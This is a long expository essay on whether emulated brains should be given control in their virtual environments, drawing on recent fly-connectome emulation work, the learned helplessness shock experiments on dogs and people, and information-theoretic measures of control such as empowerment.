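# Learned helplessness, control, and whether emulated minds should be given agency in their virtual environments

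## Emulated minds and the environments they would run in

A whole-brain emulation, or emulation, is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain, neuron by neuron, closely enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, researchers would scan the brain of an animal or person in fine detail, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. The emulation would also need a virtual environment, meaning a simulated body and surroundings that supply its sensory input and respond to its motor output. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the emulation, would set the rules of that environment. Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain in this sense, not even a fly's. But engineers have begun to attach models of insect brains to simulated bodies, and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about what people would owe to an emulation that could feel.

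*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only gives the same outputs as the original, and an emulation if it gives them for the same internal reasons. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it. This distinction matters for welfare because what scientists know about suffering in a living animal applies to software only if the software works the way the animal does.

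Zanichelli and colleagues require even a "minimal" emulation to have a complete and verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and several interacting systems of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. Wiring diagrams, or connectomes, are the most advanced part of the work. Complete ones existed by 2025 for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction covered a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of similar size, researchers had fully checked 104 cells.

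Even a perfect wiring diagram of a brain would not produce behaviour by itself. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that much of the control of a fly's behaviour runs through its body. Most neurons that drive a muscle or organ get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same body part, which then detect the result of the movement. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who helped lead the mapping, compared earlier connectomes to a brain in a vat. She suspects that these local loops drive most actions, with the brain supervising. Her view is based on anatomy and simulated signals, and experiments on the loops have yet to confirm it. If she is right, a brain model without a body lacks much of the machinery that produces behaviour, as well as sensory input.

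A body and surroundings add a closed loop, in which the emulation's actions change what it senses next. In an open loop, its actions do not have this effect. For example, a recorded scene would play the same way whichever direction the emulation turned its head.

### A virtual fly, step by step

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company's engineers built it by combining parts that other scientists had already published. The brain model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections and is based on the connectome of an adult fly. The body has 87 joints and moves inside a physics engine, a program that computes forces and collisions.

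The neurons in the brain model are simple. Each one adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Patrick Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they were tuned very little. Every neuron has the same settings. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses in the wiring diagram multiplied by a single constant, which Shiu's team found by trial and error, and its sign is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition.

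The loop then runs in four steps.

1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons. A leg that touches sugar sets off taste neurons, and dust sets off touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model computes how that activity spreads.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts their activity into simple instructions. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, steer. Another, oDN1, sets forward speed.
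4. The body moves, and the movement changes what the legs and antennae meet next.

The brain and body synchronise every 15 milliseconds, which Eon Systems concedes may be too slow for some behaviours. The interface between them is very narrow compared with that of a real fly, which has more than 1,000 descending neurons. The company's engineers compare it to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Anyone who knows their positions can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. Separate controllers, which learned to imitate walking flies, work out the leg movements. The engineers call the activity of the fly's simulated vision somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

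They also say that the virtual fly largely lacks plasticity (lasting change in the connections between neurons), learning, hormonal changes and most internal states. Hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience all change how a living fly responds to sugar, but the virtual fly has almost nothing that could produce such changes. The lack of plasticity matters most for questions about control, because without it a brain model can act on its world but cannot learn that its actions work, or that they have stopped working.

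### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

The video alone does not show that a fly's brain is at work. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd animal to show why. They connected the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly. They randomly routed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons detect in a real worm. An artificial neural network learned to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. It learned by deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that here rewarded the network for matching the recorded movements of real flies.

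The sphinx walked very much like a fly. Brunton and colleagues call the result biologically meaningless and say it is not an emulation. Training left the worm's connectome unchanged and altered only the network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs. The team argues that a randomly wired brain would have worked equally well. The journal's editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more analysis. Reviewers welcomed *The digital sphinx* as a counterpoint to the sensationalism around such models.

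It is unclear how much of this applies to the Eon fly. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone attached it to the same body in the same way. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, did not entirely disagree. He called the fly "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model".

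The criticism seems strongest for the walking. Trained controllers supply the gait, so a lifelike walk is hardly any evidence about the wiring. The criticism is weaker for feeding and grooming, because Shiu's brain model had already reproduced those responses without a body. The model passed activity from identified sensory neurons through the fly's own wiring to neurons known to drive the behaviour. That is some evidence that the wiring preserves part of how a fly works.

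### The male fly connectome and the games

In September, an international consortium published the connectome of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. The map joins the brain through an intact neck to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a behaviour from eyes to legs (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). Eon's brain model had no nerve cord. Reconstructing the connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, and anyone can download the result.

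Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reported that programmers had connected the map of the fly's brain to Doom, Super Mario 64 and Minecraft within days of its release. In the Doom version, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, connected the map to Mario, who jumped around and kept bumping into walls. By late September there were hundreds of such demonstrations.

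*Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) presents these demonstrations as a sign that a mapped brain can turn arbitrary sensory data into functional decisions. Mineault looked for the source code and was less impressed. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find have no full loop from sensation to motor output. One plays the rhythm game Beat Saber but makes little use of its visual input, and its creator admitted that it had overtrained on a single song and could not play others. In other projects, a flexible trained network added on top of the connectome produces the behavior, much as in the sphinx. Mineault also points out that the connectome omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Running a full loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

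Some hobbyists are candid about this. *FlyJack*, in which a simulated fly based on the older female connectome plays blackjack, comes with a list of what is real and what is not. The wiring is real, but the leg gestures are scripted animations, the synapses never change, and each decision replays one of five simulation runs computed in advance.

### What the operator decides

Mineault's objection concerns the half of the loop that runs from sensation through the brain to action. The other half runs from action through the world and back to sensation. For a living mouse, physics produces that second half, so a piece of wood splinters when the mouse gnaws it. For an emulated mouse, someone has to program effects like the splintering.

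The operator controls what the emulation's acts can affect. Suppose an emulated mouse presses a virtual lever while a heat lamp makes it uncomfortable. The press could switch off the lamp every time, one time in five, or never, and the difference is a few lines of code. But often there may be no deliberate choice. A physics engine supplies weight and collisions, but someone has to program bedding that a mouse can shred or a door that it can learn to open. Because this takes work, most of what an emulation does in its virtual world could easily end up having no effect.

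The operator also controls how events affect the brain. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly a stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how far a descending neuron turns the body. Wormuth made damage in Doom stimulate two dopamine cells as reinforcement, though neither the game nor the connectome required this.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes Anders Sandberg, a pioneer of the ethics of emulation, who warned that anyone with access to the system could erase or alter an emulation, or copy it without its noticing. Chomanski also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who write that the manager of a simulated world would have "godlike powers" and could cause disasters in it, adjust its inhabitants' psychology, or return everything to an earlier save point. This last power directly affects an emulation's control over its environment, because it undoes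 whatever the emulation has achieved since the save point. It can also erase what the emulation has learned, since an emulation restored from a backup would lose any memories formed after that backup, as Sandberg noted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*.

Chomanski considers this extreme vulnerability because the emulation needs things that it can get only from the operator, who is free to withhold them. Small children are in a similar position, but they grow out of it, and an emulated adult might never do so. He does not conclude that creating emulations is always wrong. In his example, a man holds a remote control over a child's brain and life. Chomanski judges this permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but monstrous in a world of sadists. Whether such power is permissible therefore depends on what stops people from abusing it, and he prefers several competing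 institutions to one central authority. His argument is also compatible with the point that an operator with all these powers can still build a world in which the emulation's actions make a difference.

### Treating the copy like the original

This matters morally only if an emulation can be harmed, and no test can settle that at present. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for deciding how to act in the meantime. As quoted by BioEdge, the principle is that people should start by assuming that an emulation "could have the same mental properties" as the animal or person it copies. They should then treat it with the care they would owe the original, so a procedure too cruel for a laboratory mouse would also be too cruel for an emulated one. In a talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) argued that because nobody can know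 whether a virtual animal suffers or is just numbers in a computer, it is better to be safe than sorry.

The principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty, but a sceptic can accept the uncertainty and still doubt that the risk is large. Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a copy at the level of whole neurons might feel nothing, and precautions on its behalf would burden researchers and benefit no one. Sandberg's claim that a copy could have feelings still stands, since Mandelbaum has not shown that it must feel nothing. But the case for precaution weakens the less a model resembles the original.

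The case for giving emulated minds agency is weak for the emulated flies of 2026. Mineault states that they are not conscious. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, also thinks sentience unlikely, though the games left him uneasy and he would like people to start practising some respect. As he observes, scientists have bred and etherised millions of real fruit flies, so treating a virtual fly like a real one would not require much by current custom. The case would be stronger for an emulated mouse, and stronger still for an emulated person.

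To apply the principle to them, an operator has to know what the original needs. Freedom from pain is an obvious candidate. The original may also need control, meaning the ability to change the probability of an outcome by acting or not acting. The main reason to consider control a need is learned helplessness, the passivity and fear that follow painful events an animal cannot stop. If animals and people need control and their emulations would inherit the need, an operator could harm an emulation merely by running it in a world where nothing it does has any effect. Should operators have to give emulated minds real control over things that matter to them?

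## The shock experiments and the theory of learned helplessness

The evidence that animals need control goes back to an accidental finding in a study of fear. In the mid-1960s Richard Solomon and his students at the University of Pennsylvania were testing a theory of how animals learn to avoid danger. On this theory, a dog that jumps a hurdle when a warning light comes on is escaping the fear the light arouses. Any frightening signal should then trigger the jump, even one the dog has never met near the hurdle. To test this, two graduate students, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, first taught dogs to fear a signal and then tried to teach them to jump. Baratta, Seligman and Maier recall in *From helplessness to controllability* that the fear training paired a tone with a shock to the feet 64 times. Afterwards most of the dogs failed to learn the jump and took shocks they could have ended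 by crossing to the other side of a box.

This was a nuisance for Solomon's project. *From Helplessness to Hope*, by Maier, Peterson and Schwartz, reports that the students got round it by teaching the jump first. But two other graduate students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, thought the nuisance might be more interesting than the theory. In fear conditioning, nothing the animal does affects the shock, and they wondered whether that was the cause.

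### The first experiments

In *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) gave dogs the shocks without the tone. They strapped each dog into a cloth harness with its legs hanging through four holes, held its head still between two panels, and taped electrodes to its hind feet. In the main version, the dog then received 64 five-second shocks, about a minute and a half apart and without warning.

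A day later they put the dog in a shuttlebox, which has two compartments separated by a barrier, here as high as the dog's shoulder. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later current ran through the floor until the dog jumped the barrier or 50 seconds had passed. Untreated dogs barked, yelped and ran about until they got over. Dogs that had received shocks in the harness began much the same way, but soon stopped moving and stayed silent until the current went off. Eight untreated dogs failed to escape on 16 of their 80 trials, while eight dogs from the harness failed on 68 of 80, and five of those eight never escaped. The harness dogs were physically able to jump, since some crossed the barrier between trials.

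A current about 40% stronger in the shuttlebox did not get the dogs moving, which is evidence against the idea that they had got used to shock. Another possibility was that they had learned in the harness to tense or shift in a way that eased the pain, and that this habit now interfered with jumping. To rule that out, Overmier and Seligman shocked dogs paralysed with curare, which blocks the muscles but does not dull pain, and kept them breathing with a machine. These dogs also failed later, on 47 of 80 trials, compared with 13 of 80 for dogs that had been paralysed but not shocked. In all, 24 dogs received shocks while paralysed.

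Overmier and Seligman suggested that the dogs had learned to be helpless, and that dogs with some control over the shocks might be spared.

### Giving some dogs control

*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) tested this with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group were shocked in a harness and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads, which all eight learned to do. Yoked dogs received the same number of shocks, but their presses did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group's average for that trial, so the shocks grew shorter as the escape dogs got faster. Most yoked dogs stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks in the harness. All 24 dogs had ten trials in the shuttlebox.

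| Group | Experience in the harness | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Shock that a head press ended | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | Equal shock, presses useless | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| Untreated | None | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

A week later Seligman and Maier put the six yoked dogs that had performed worst through ten more trials, and five of them never escaped the shock. Another yoked dog had died during the harness treatment, and the experimenters left it out of the results.

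Seligman and Maier also discarded two escape dogs that never learned to press the panel. This could have biased the result by removing slow learners from only one group. They replied that one of the two escaped normally in the shuttlebox 48 hours later (the other was too ill to test). This is weak evidence, since Overmier and Seligman had found that even helpless dogs recover by then. But if both dogs had been kept in the study and had failed, the failures would have been two of ten escape dogs and six of eight dogs given inescapable shock, which is still a large difference.

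Seligman and Maier then asked whether control could protect a dog in advance. Nine dogs had ten trials of escapable shock in the shuttlebox, then 64 inescapable shocks in the harness, then 30 more shuttlebox trials. They went on escaping about as well as dogs that had received no shocks in the harness. They also pressed the useless panels more than dogs new to shock did, as if they still expected something to work. Nine other dogs began with shuttlebox shocks they could not end, and got no protection. Seligman and Maier called the protective effect immunization. Without this protection, a dog that never jumped in the experiment's 40 trials took 2,000 seconds of shock, more than half an hour.

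The immunized dogs had practised in the same box in which they were later tested, so they might have benefited from having already learned to jump. An unpublished experiment by Maier and a colleague used different tasks for the practice and the test. Rats that had first learned to stop shock by turning a small wheel with their paws later escaped better in a shuttlebox, despite receiving inescapable shock in between. The protection was only partial, but it could not have come from practising the escape response, because turning a wheel does not teach a rat to run.

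### What yoking can and cannot show

Psychologists call this three-group arrangement the triadic design. The escape and yoked animals receive the same shocks, so if only the yoked animals fail later, the cause must be their inability to end the shocks rather than pain alone.

Russell Church, an American psychologist, had argued in 1964 that yoking can by itself produce differences between groups. Suppose control does nothing, but some dogs suffer more than others from a long shock, and these sensitive dogs press the panel sooner. In the escape group, the sensitive dogs get short shocks. In the yoked group, the length of a shock does not depend on the dog that receives it, so some sensitive dogs get long ones. The yoked group suffers more in total, although both groups receive the same shocks on average and no dog has learned anything about control. Assigning the dogs to groups at random does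 not prevent this, because the mismatch arises after they are assigned.

Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, replied in a footnote that Church's criticism concerns experiments that use yoked animals as the comparison group, whereas in their work the yoked animals are the experimental group. This does not really meet the objection, since calling the yoked dogs the experimental group does not make their shocks suit them any better. Comparing shock totals with failures gives a better answer. One of Overmier and Seligman's groups received a total of only 32 seconds of inescapable shock and failed on 42 of 80 trials. Seligman and Maier's escape dogs received about 226 seconds of shock and failed on 21 of 80. These groups come from two different experiments, but a mismatch in dose can hardly explain why dogs that received about seven times as much shock failed half as often.

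### The theory of 1976

By 1969 the group had studied about 150 dogs after inescapable shock. Two thirds became helpless and one third escaped normally, with none in between. Maier and Seligman proposed that an animal tracks how likely an outcome is when it acts and when it does not. If shock is just as likely to end when the animal does nothing as when it tries any response, the animal learns that its actions make no difference and expects the same in future. On this theory, the harm comes from this expectation and takes three forms.

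It weakens motivation. Part of the reason to try is the expectation that trying will help, so an animal without that expectation tries less.

Learned helplessness also interferes with learning. About a third of the helpless dogs sat through several shocks, jumped once and escaped, then went back to taking the shocks. Dogs that had not been given inescapable shocks usually needed only one success to learn. The theory implied that helpless dogs could be treated by showing them repeatedly that crossing works. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) dragged three helpless dogs from side to side on leashes while the current was on. The dogs began to cross by themselves after 20, 35 and 50 crossings, and all three recovered fully.

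The evidence on emotion was more mixed. In a 1958 experiment, four "executive" monkeys that could prevent shocks developed ulcers and died, while their yoked partners did not. But the experimenters had given the executive role to the first four monkeys that started pressing the lever, and these may have been the most easily upset. When Jay Weiss repeated the comparison with rats and assigned them at random, the rats with control had fewer and milder ulcers. Seligman proposed that an animal under shock stays afraid until it learns whether it has control, and that its fear gives way to depression if it learns it has none.

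Maier and Seligman also described rhesus monkeys that had learned to press a single lever to cool an overheated chamber and stop noise, glare and mild shocks. The experimenter, Charles Stroebel, then withdrew the lever so that the monkeys could see it but not press it. None of these stressors occurred again, yet the monkeys became listless and ill-groomed, and three pulled at their hair almost compulsively. This suggests that losing control can cause distress even when nothing painful happens afterwards. But the monkeys could not know that the stressors were over, so they may have been dreading them.

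Maier and Seligman saw the dogs' failure strictly as a matter of learning, and at first gave no weight to the stress of the shocks. They therefore predicted that giving an animal food regardless of what it did would also impair its ability to learn how to obtain food. If they were right, even an entirely pleasant virtual environment could do an emulation some harm when everything good in it arrives regardless of what the emulation does.

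Experiments with pigeons gave this some support. Birds that had received free food were slower to start pecking a lit key for food than birds that had earned it by pressing a treadle. Critics replied that the free-food birds had just learned to stand by the hopper. In a follow-up designed to address part of this criticism, free food again slowed learning. Maier and Seligman still warned that many such results could be explained in other ways. Slower learning also doesn't show that the pigeons were suffering.

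### Rival explanations

The theory met strong resistance, because most learning theorists of the time avoided talk of what animals expect. One alternative explanation, learned inactivity, was that struggling in a harness might make shock hurt more, so the animal learns to hold still, which later prevents it from jumping. The curare experiment already counted against this idea, and Maier tested it directly in 1970 by training dogs to keep still. He placed panels about six millimetres from each dog's head, and a shock ended only if the dog touched none of them for a set time. If stillness were the problem, these dogs should have done at least as badly as yoked dogs. They were slow to start jumping in the shuttlebox, but they all learned to, whereas half of the yoked dogs never did in twelve days of testing. Inescapable shock might still train an even stronger habit of stillness, but a defender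 of learned inactivity would have to show that such a habit exists.

Weiss and his colleagues offered a chemical explanation. Severe stress uses up noradrenaline, which the brain needs to produce movement, so the animal may be unable to move enough to learn. Rats that had swum for three and a half minutes in water at 2°C failed in the shuttlebox half an hour later, while rats from warm water did well. The idea could also explain why dogs recovered within two days, since the brain replaces its noradrenaline.

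Maier and Seligman thought that Weiss had found a real effect, but one different from learned helplessness. His rats came out of the icy water limp and hardly able to right themselves, but escaped normally a day later, whereas helpless animals still fail after a day. Also, most of the measurements of depleted noradrenaline came from rats that were shocked for at least 20 hours, at three or more times the current that Maier and Seligman used on rats in sessions of about an hour.

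Maier and another colleague, Testa, found more direct evidence against both rival explanations. After inescapable shock, rats did badly at a task in which they had to cross the shuttlebox twice to end a shock. When the experimenters interrupted the current for one second after the first crossing, the rats learned as well as any others. These rats could normally learn to cross once to end a shock, but they did badly if it stopped a second after they crossed. Both changes left the required movements the same and altered only how easily the rats could notice that the movements worked. In later experiments, animals had to hold back a movement to escape. Maier and colleagues report that animals with a history of uncontrollable shock kept moving and so failed, which neither stillness nor exhaustion can explain.

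The rival explanations were partly right, since animals do often move less after uncontrollable shock. Maier and Seligman accepted that such shock could change an animal in several ways at once.

### Noise, puzzles and blame

*Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (Hiroto, 1974) adapted the three-group experiment for people, replacing the shock with an unpleasant tone. Students who had at first been unable to stop the tone tended to sit through it later, when they could have ended it by moving a hand across a box.

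Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, asked whether helplessness spreads from one kind of task to another. They divided 96 students into twelve groups of eight. The experimenter told some students that they could do something to stop a loud tone, which they then heard 45 times. For one set of these students, nothing they did could stop it. Others tried to work out which feature of a series of patterns the experimenter had in mind. In the insoluble version, the experimenter had no feature in mind, called guesses right or wrong on a fixed schedule, and rejected every final answer. The students then faced either a tone that they could stop or 20 anagrams that all followed one pattern.

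The inescapable tone made students worse at stopping a later tone and at solving anagrams. Insoluble puzzles made them worse at stopping the tone. The two effects that carried over from one kind of task to the other each appeared on two of the three measures. Insoluble puzzles had no reliable effect on anagrams until Hiroto and Seligman repeated that experiment with four puzzles instead of three. Repeating only the failed experiment, and with a stronger treatment, made a positive result easier to get. The groups were also small, and the students knew that both tasks belonged to one study, so there is no sign that any of them left the laboratory helpless.

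Students in all groups reported trying equally hard during the test, which fits the theory badly because loss of motivation was supposed to be a main effect. The result is less of a problem for the theory's claim about learning. In an earlier experiment with inescapable shock, however, 60% of students explained their passivity by saying that they had no control and saw no point in trying.

A person who fails at an insoluble puzzle may think that nobody could have solved it, or that a cleverer person would have. This distinction never came up with dogs, and the theory of 1976 treated the two cases alike. *Learned helplessness in humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) revised the theory so that the effects depend on how people explain their failures. If the explanation is internal, meaning that people blame themselves, it lowers their self-esteem as well as their effort. If it is stable,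 meaning that they expect the cause to last, the helplessness lasts too. If it is global, meaning that they think the cause operates everywhere, the helplessness spreads to other situations. A student who fails a mathematics exam and concludes that she is stupid has given an explanation that is internal, stable and global. If she blames a badly written exam instead, she should recover by the next one.

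This helps to explain why people react so differently to the same failure. It also means that an emulated person who knew the operator had made her world unresponsive would have less reason to despise herself than if she blamed her own incompetence, though she might still expect nothing she did there to work. The revision explains little about dogs and rats, because nobody supposes that they assign blame.

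### What the theory could not explain

The most awkward result for the theory was in the first paper. Overmier and Seligman gave dogs a single session of inescapable shock, then tested separate groups 24 and 48 hours later. The dogs tested at 24 hours failed on 57 of 80 trials, but those tested at 48 hours failed on only 18, about the same as untreated dogs. If the dogs had learned that they couldn't control the shock, it is odd that they would forget it within two days.

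Maier and Seligman suggested that a dog's older memories of having control gradually crowd out what it learned from the shocks. They noted that four sessions of shock produced lasting helplessness in mongrels, while two were enough for beagles raised in laboratory cages, which had controlled little in their lives. They admitted that they had thought of this explanation only after seeing the results. It may also explain why the rats in their experiments, which had grown up in cages, still failed to escape shock a week after one session. But in 2023, Baratta and colleagues wrote that helplessness usually lasts two to three days, and listed its brevity among the things the theory had never explained well.

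The theory did not account for the range of the effects either. Rats also fight less, eat and drink less, sleep badly and acquire new fears more easily after inescapable shock, but not after equal escapable shock. An expectation that acts are useless might explain why a rat stops trying to escape, but it does not explain why the rat becomes more easily frightened or why uncontrollable stress makes animals respond more strongly to morphine.

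These problems stemmed from an assumption that seemed obvious in 1967, that the yoked dogs must have learned something because they behaved strangely. Maier and Seligman did not consider that shock might produce passivity without any learning, and that the escape dogs were the ones that had learned something. Both men came to believe this decades later.

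## What control is, and how it differs from choice, predictability and agency

If the escape dogs were the ones that learned something, they learned that they had control. To learn this, a dog has to notice what happens when it does not press the panel as well as when it does, because a shock that stops after a press might have been about to stop anyway.

Most learning theorists of the 1960s thought that animals got by with less. On their view, an act becomes stronger when relief closely follows it and weaker when relief does not. As Baratta and colleagues explain, learning of this kind depends on only one number, the probability of the outcome given the act. Maier and Seligman's theory also needs the probability of the outcome without the act. The difference between the two probabilities is the contingency:

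contingency = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

Suppose that the act is turning a wheel and the outcome is that a shock ends within five seconds. Here are four invented cases.

| Case | Shock ends in time after a turn | Shock ends in time without a turn | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working wheel | 95% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Yoked wheel | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Yoked wheel, mostly short shocks | 90% | 90% | 0 |
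| Wheel that prolongs shock | 5% | 60% | −0.55 |

The rat with mostly short shocks gets relief after nine in ten turns of its wheel, almost as often as the rat whose wheel works. From that rate alone, it would conclude that its wheel works too. It can learn that turning is pointless only from the shocks during which it sat still. The rat whose wheel prolongs shock does have control, but has to use it by leaving the wheel alone. An animal lacks control over an outcome only if the contingency is zero for everything it can do.

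The contingency also depends on which outcome one picks. If the outcome is that the shock ends within an hour, even a working wheel has a contingency of zero, because every shock will have ended by then whether or not the rat turns the wheel. A rat that can end a shock may also be unable to prevent the next one. Control is always over something in particular, such as when an event starts or how long it lasts.

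Frequent success can feel like control. In Hew and Bramley's *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, 93 people played an online game in which they tried to keep one slider inside a target zone by moving two others. People with a large zone, who succeeded more easily, rated their control higher, but the size of the zone had no detectable effect on how much they acted later. People who had trained with sliders that worked weakly and erratically acted less afterwards, when everyone's sliders worked equally well. One weakness is that the low-control training also had much more random noise, which made the game less predictable as well as less controllable.

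### Many acts and many outcomes

Contingency deals with one act and one outcome at a time, while an emulated mouse could do a great many things with a great many results. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe a measure that covers them all at once. They call it empowerment, and define it as the most information that an agent could send from its muscles or motors, through the environment, to its own senses:

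empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the act, S is what the agent later senses, and I is the mutual information between them, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing acts because the measure concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does.

If a mouse has four possible acts and each produces a different sensation, an observer who knew only the sensation could work out which act the mouse chose. That is two bits of information, because two yes-or-no questions can identify one of four acts. If the acts produce only two different sensations, the mouse has one bit, and if they all produce the same sensation, it has none. Perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026). Acts with unreliable effects give less. For the working wheel in the table,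 the choice between turning and not turning gives about 0.62 bits instead of one, if the rat senses only whether the shock ended in time. For both yoked wheels, the choice gives zero bits.

Empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive. If an emulated mouse's lever opened a door in a part of the virtual world that the mouse could never see or visit, the lever would add nothing to the mouse's empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues report that in simple grid worlds, empowerment jumps when an object that the agent can manipulate comes within reach. An empty arena would therefore provide less empowerment than one with objects to push.

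In the original calculation of empowerment, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions without observing what happens along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which a person can respond to events as they occur, which is closer to how animals behave. Both versions require a lot of computation. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard method as too slow for a robot to use while it operates.

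Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the value of unused options with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. They suggest that evolution may have produced animals that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no particular goal. If so, animals would seek control for its own sake. Salge and colleagues say the evidence does not yet settle this, and most of their examples are simulated agents.

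### How an animal could detect control

Empowerment describes the connection between an agent and its world, whatever the agent believes about it. In *Psychiatry*, Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan model that belief. They start from the idea that an agent has more control if repeating an act brings the same result. An agent enters a new environment with some expectation about how reliable acts will be there, then updates it with experience using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

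They illustrate this with slot machines that pay between 1 and 5 points. After N pulls of a machine, the agent's probability that the next pull will pay r points is

P(r) = (α × B(r) + N(r)) / (α + N)

where N(r) is how many of those pulls paid r, and B(r) is the agent's guess before any pull, here one in five for every payment. The number α is small for an agent that expects reliable machines and large for one that expects erratic ones. Say that a new machine pays 5 on its first pull. With α at 0.1, the agent gives a 93% chance that it will pay 5 again. With α at 10, it gives only 27%.

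How much control an agent expects affects whether exploring is worthwhile. Suppose an agent has a familiar machine that averages 3.2 points and an untried one that it expects to average 3. With one pull left, it should choose the familiar machine. With several pulls left, an agent that expects control should try the new one, because a machine that gives a good result will probably keep doing so. An agent that expects little control has less reason to try it, since one good result would hardly predict another.

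Huys and colleagues tested the model on 17 healthy volunteers and 15 people with depression, who chose between such machines in an imaginary casino. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire played as if they expected less control. The link was strongest in the second half of the game, when reliable machines had replaced noisy ones. The study was small. Also, the healthy volunteers played for money and the patients, for ethical reasons, did not, which could account for some of the difference.

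The Bayesian account helps explain how helplessness could sustain itself. As *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* points out, people learn what acting achieves only if they act. A dog that expects nothing to work stays where it is, so it never learns that jumping ends the shock. Dragging the dogs across the shuttlebox gave them the evidence they weren't getting on their own.

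But reliability is only part of control, as Huys and colleagues themselves observe. If every act leads without fail to the same outcome, the world is perfectly reliable and the agent has hardly any control. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, avoid this problem by asking whether knowing the agent's act improves a prediction of what happens next:

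controllability = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)

H is entropy (uncertainty in bits), S is the present state of the world, S′ is the next state and A is the act. In their example, a driver has to take account of her own hands to predict where the car will go, whereas a passenger can ignore his own hands and predict it by watching the driver's.

In the experiment, people saw one of three shapes and picked one of three colours, and then another shape appeared. Under some hidden rules, the colour determined which shape was likely to come next. Under others, the current shape determined it and the colour was irrelevant. The rules were probabilistic and changed without warning, but a version without chance shows how the formula works. If the colour fixes the next shape and a person picks colours at random, someone who knows only the current shape faces three equally likely possibilities, or 1.58 bits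 of uncertainty. Knowing the colour as well removes all of that uncertainty, so controllability is 1.58 bits. If instead a circle always leads to a square, a square to a triangle and a triangle to a circle, knowing the colour removes no uncertainty, so controllability is zero even though the person can predict every shape.

Ligneul and colleagues propose that people compare two running predictions, one from an "actor" model that includes their own actions and one from a "spectator" model that leaves them out. A computer model built on this comparison matched 72.1% of people's judgments about whether they had control, a modest improvement on the 66.5% matched by an actor model alone. In a further experiment, people who had just received electric shocks they could not control relied more on the spectator model, especially if they were anxious.

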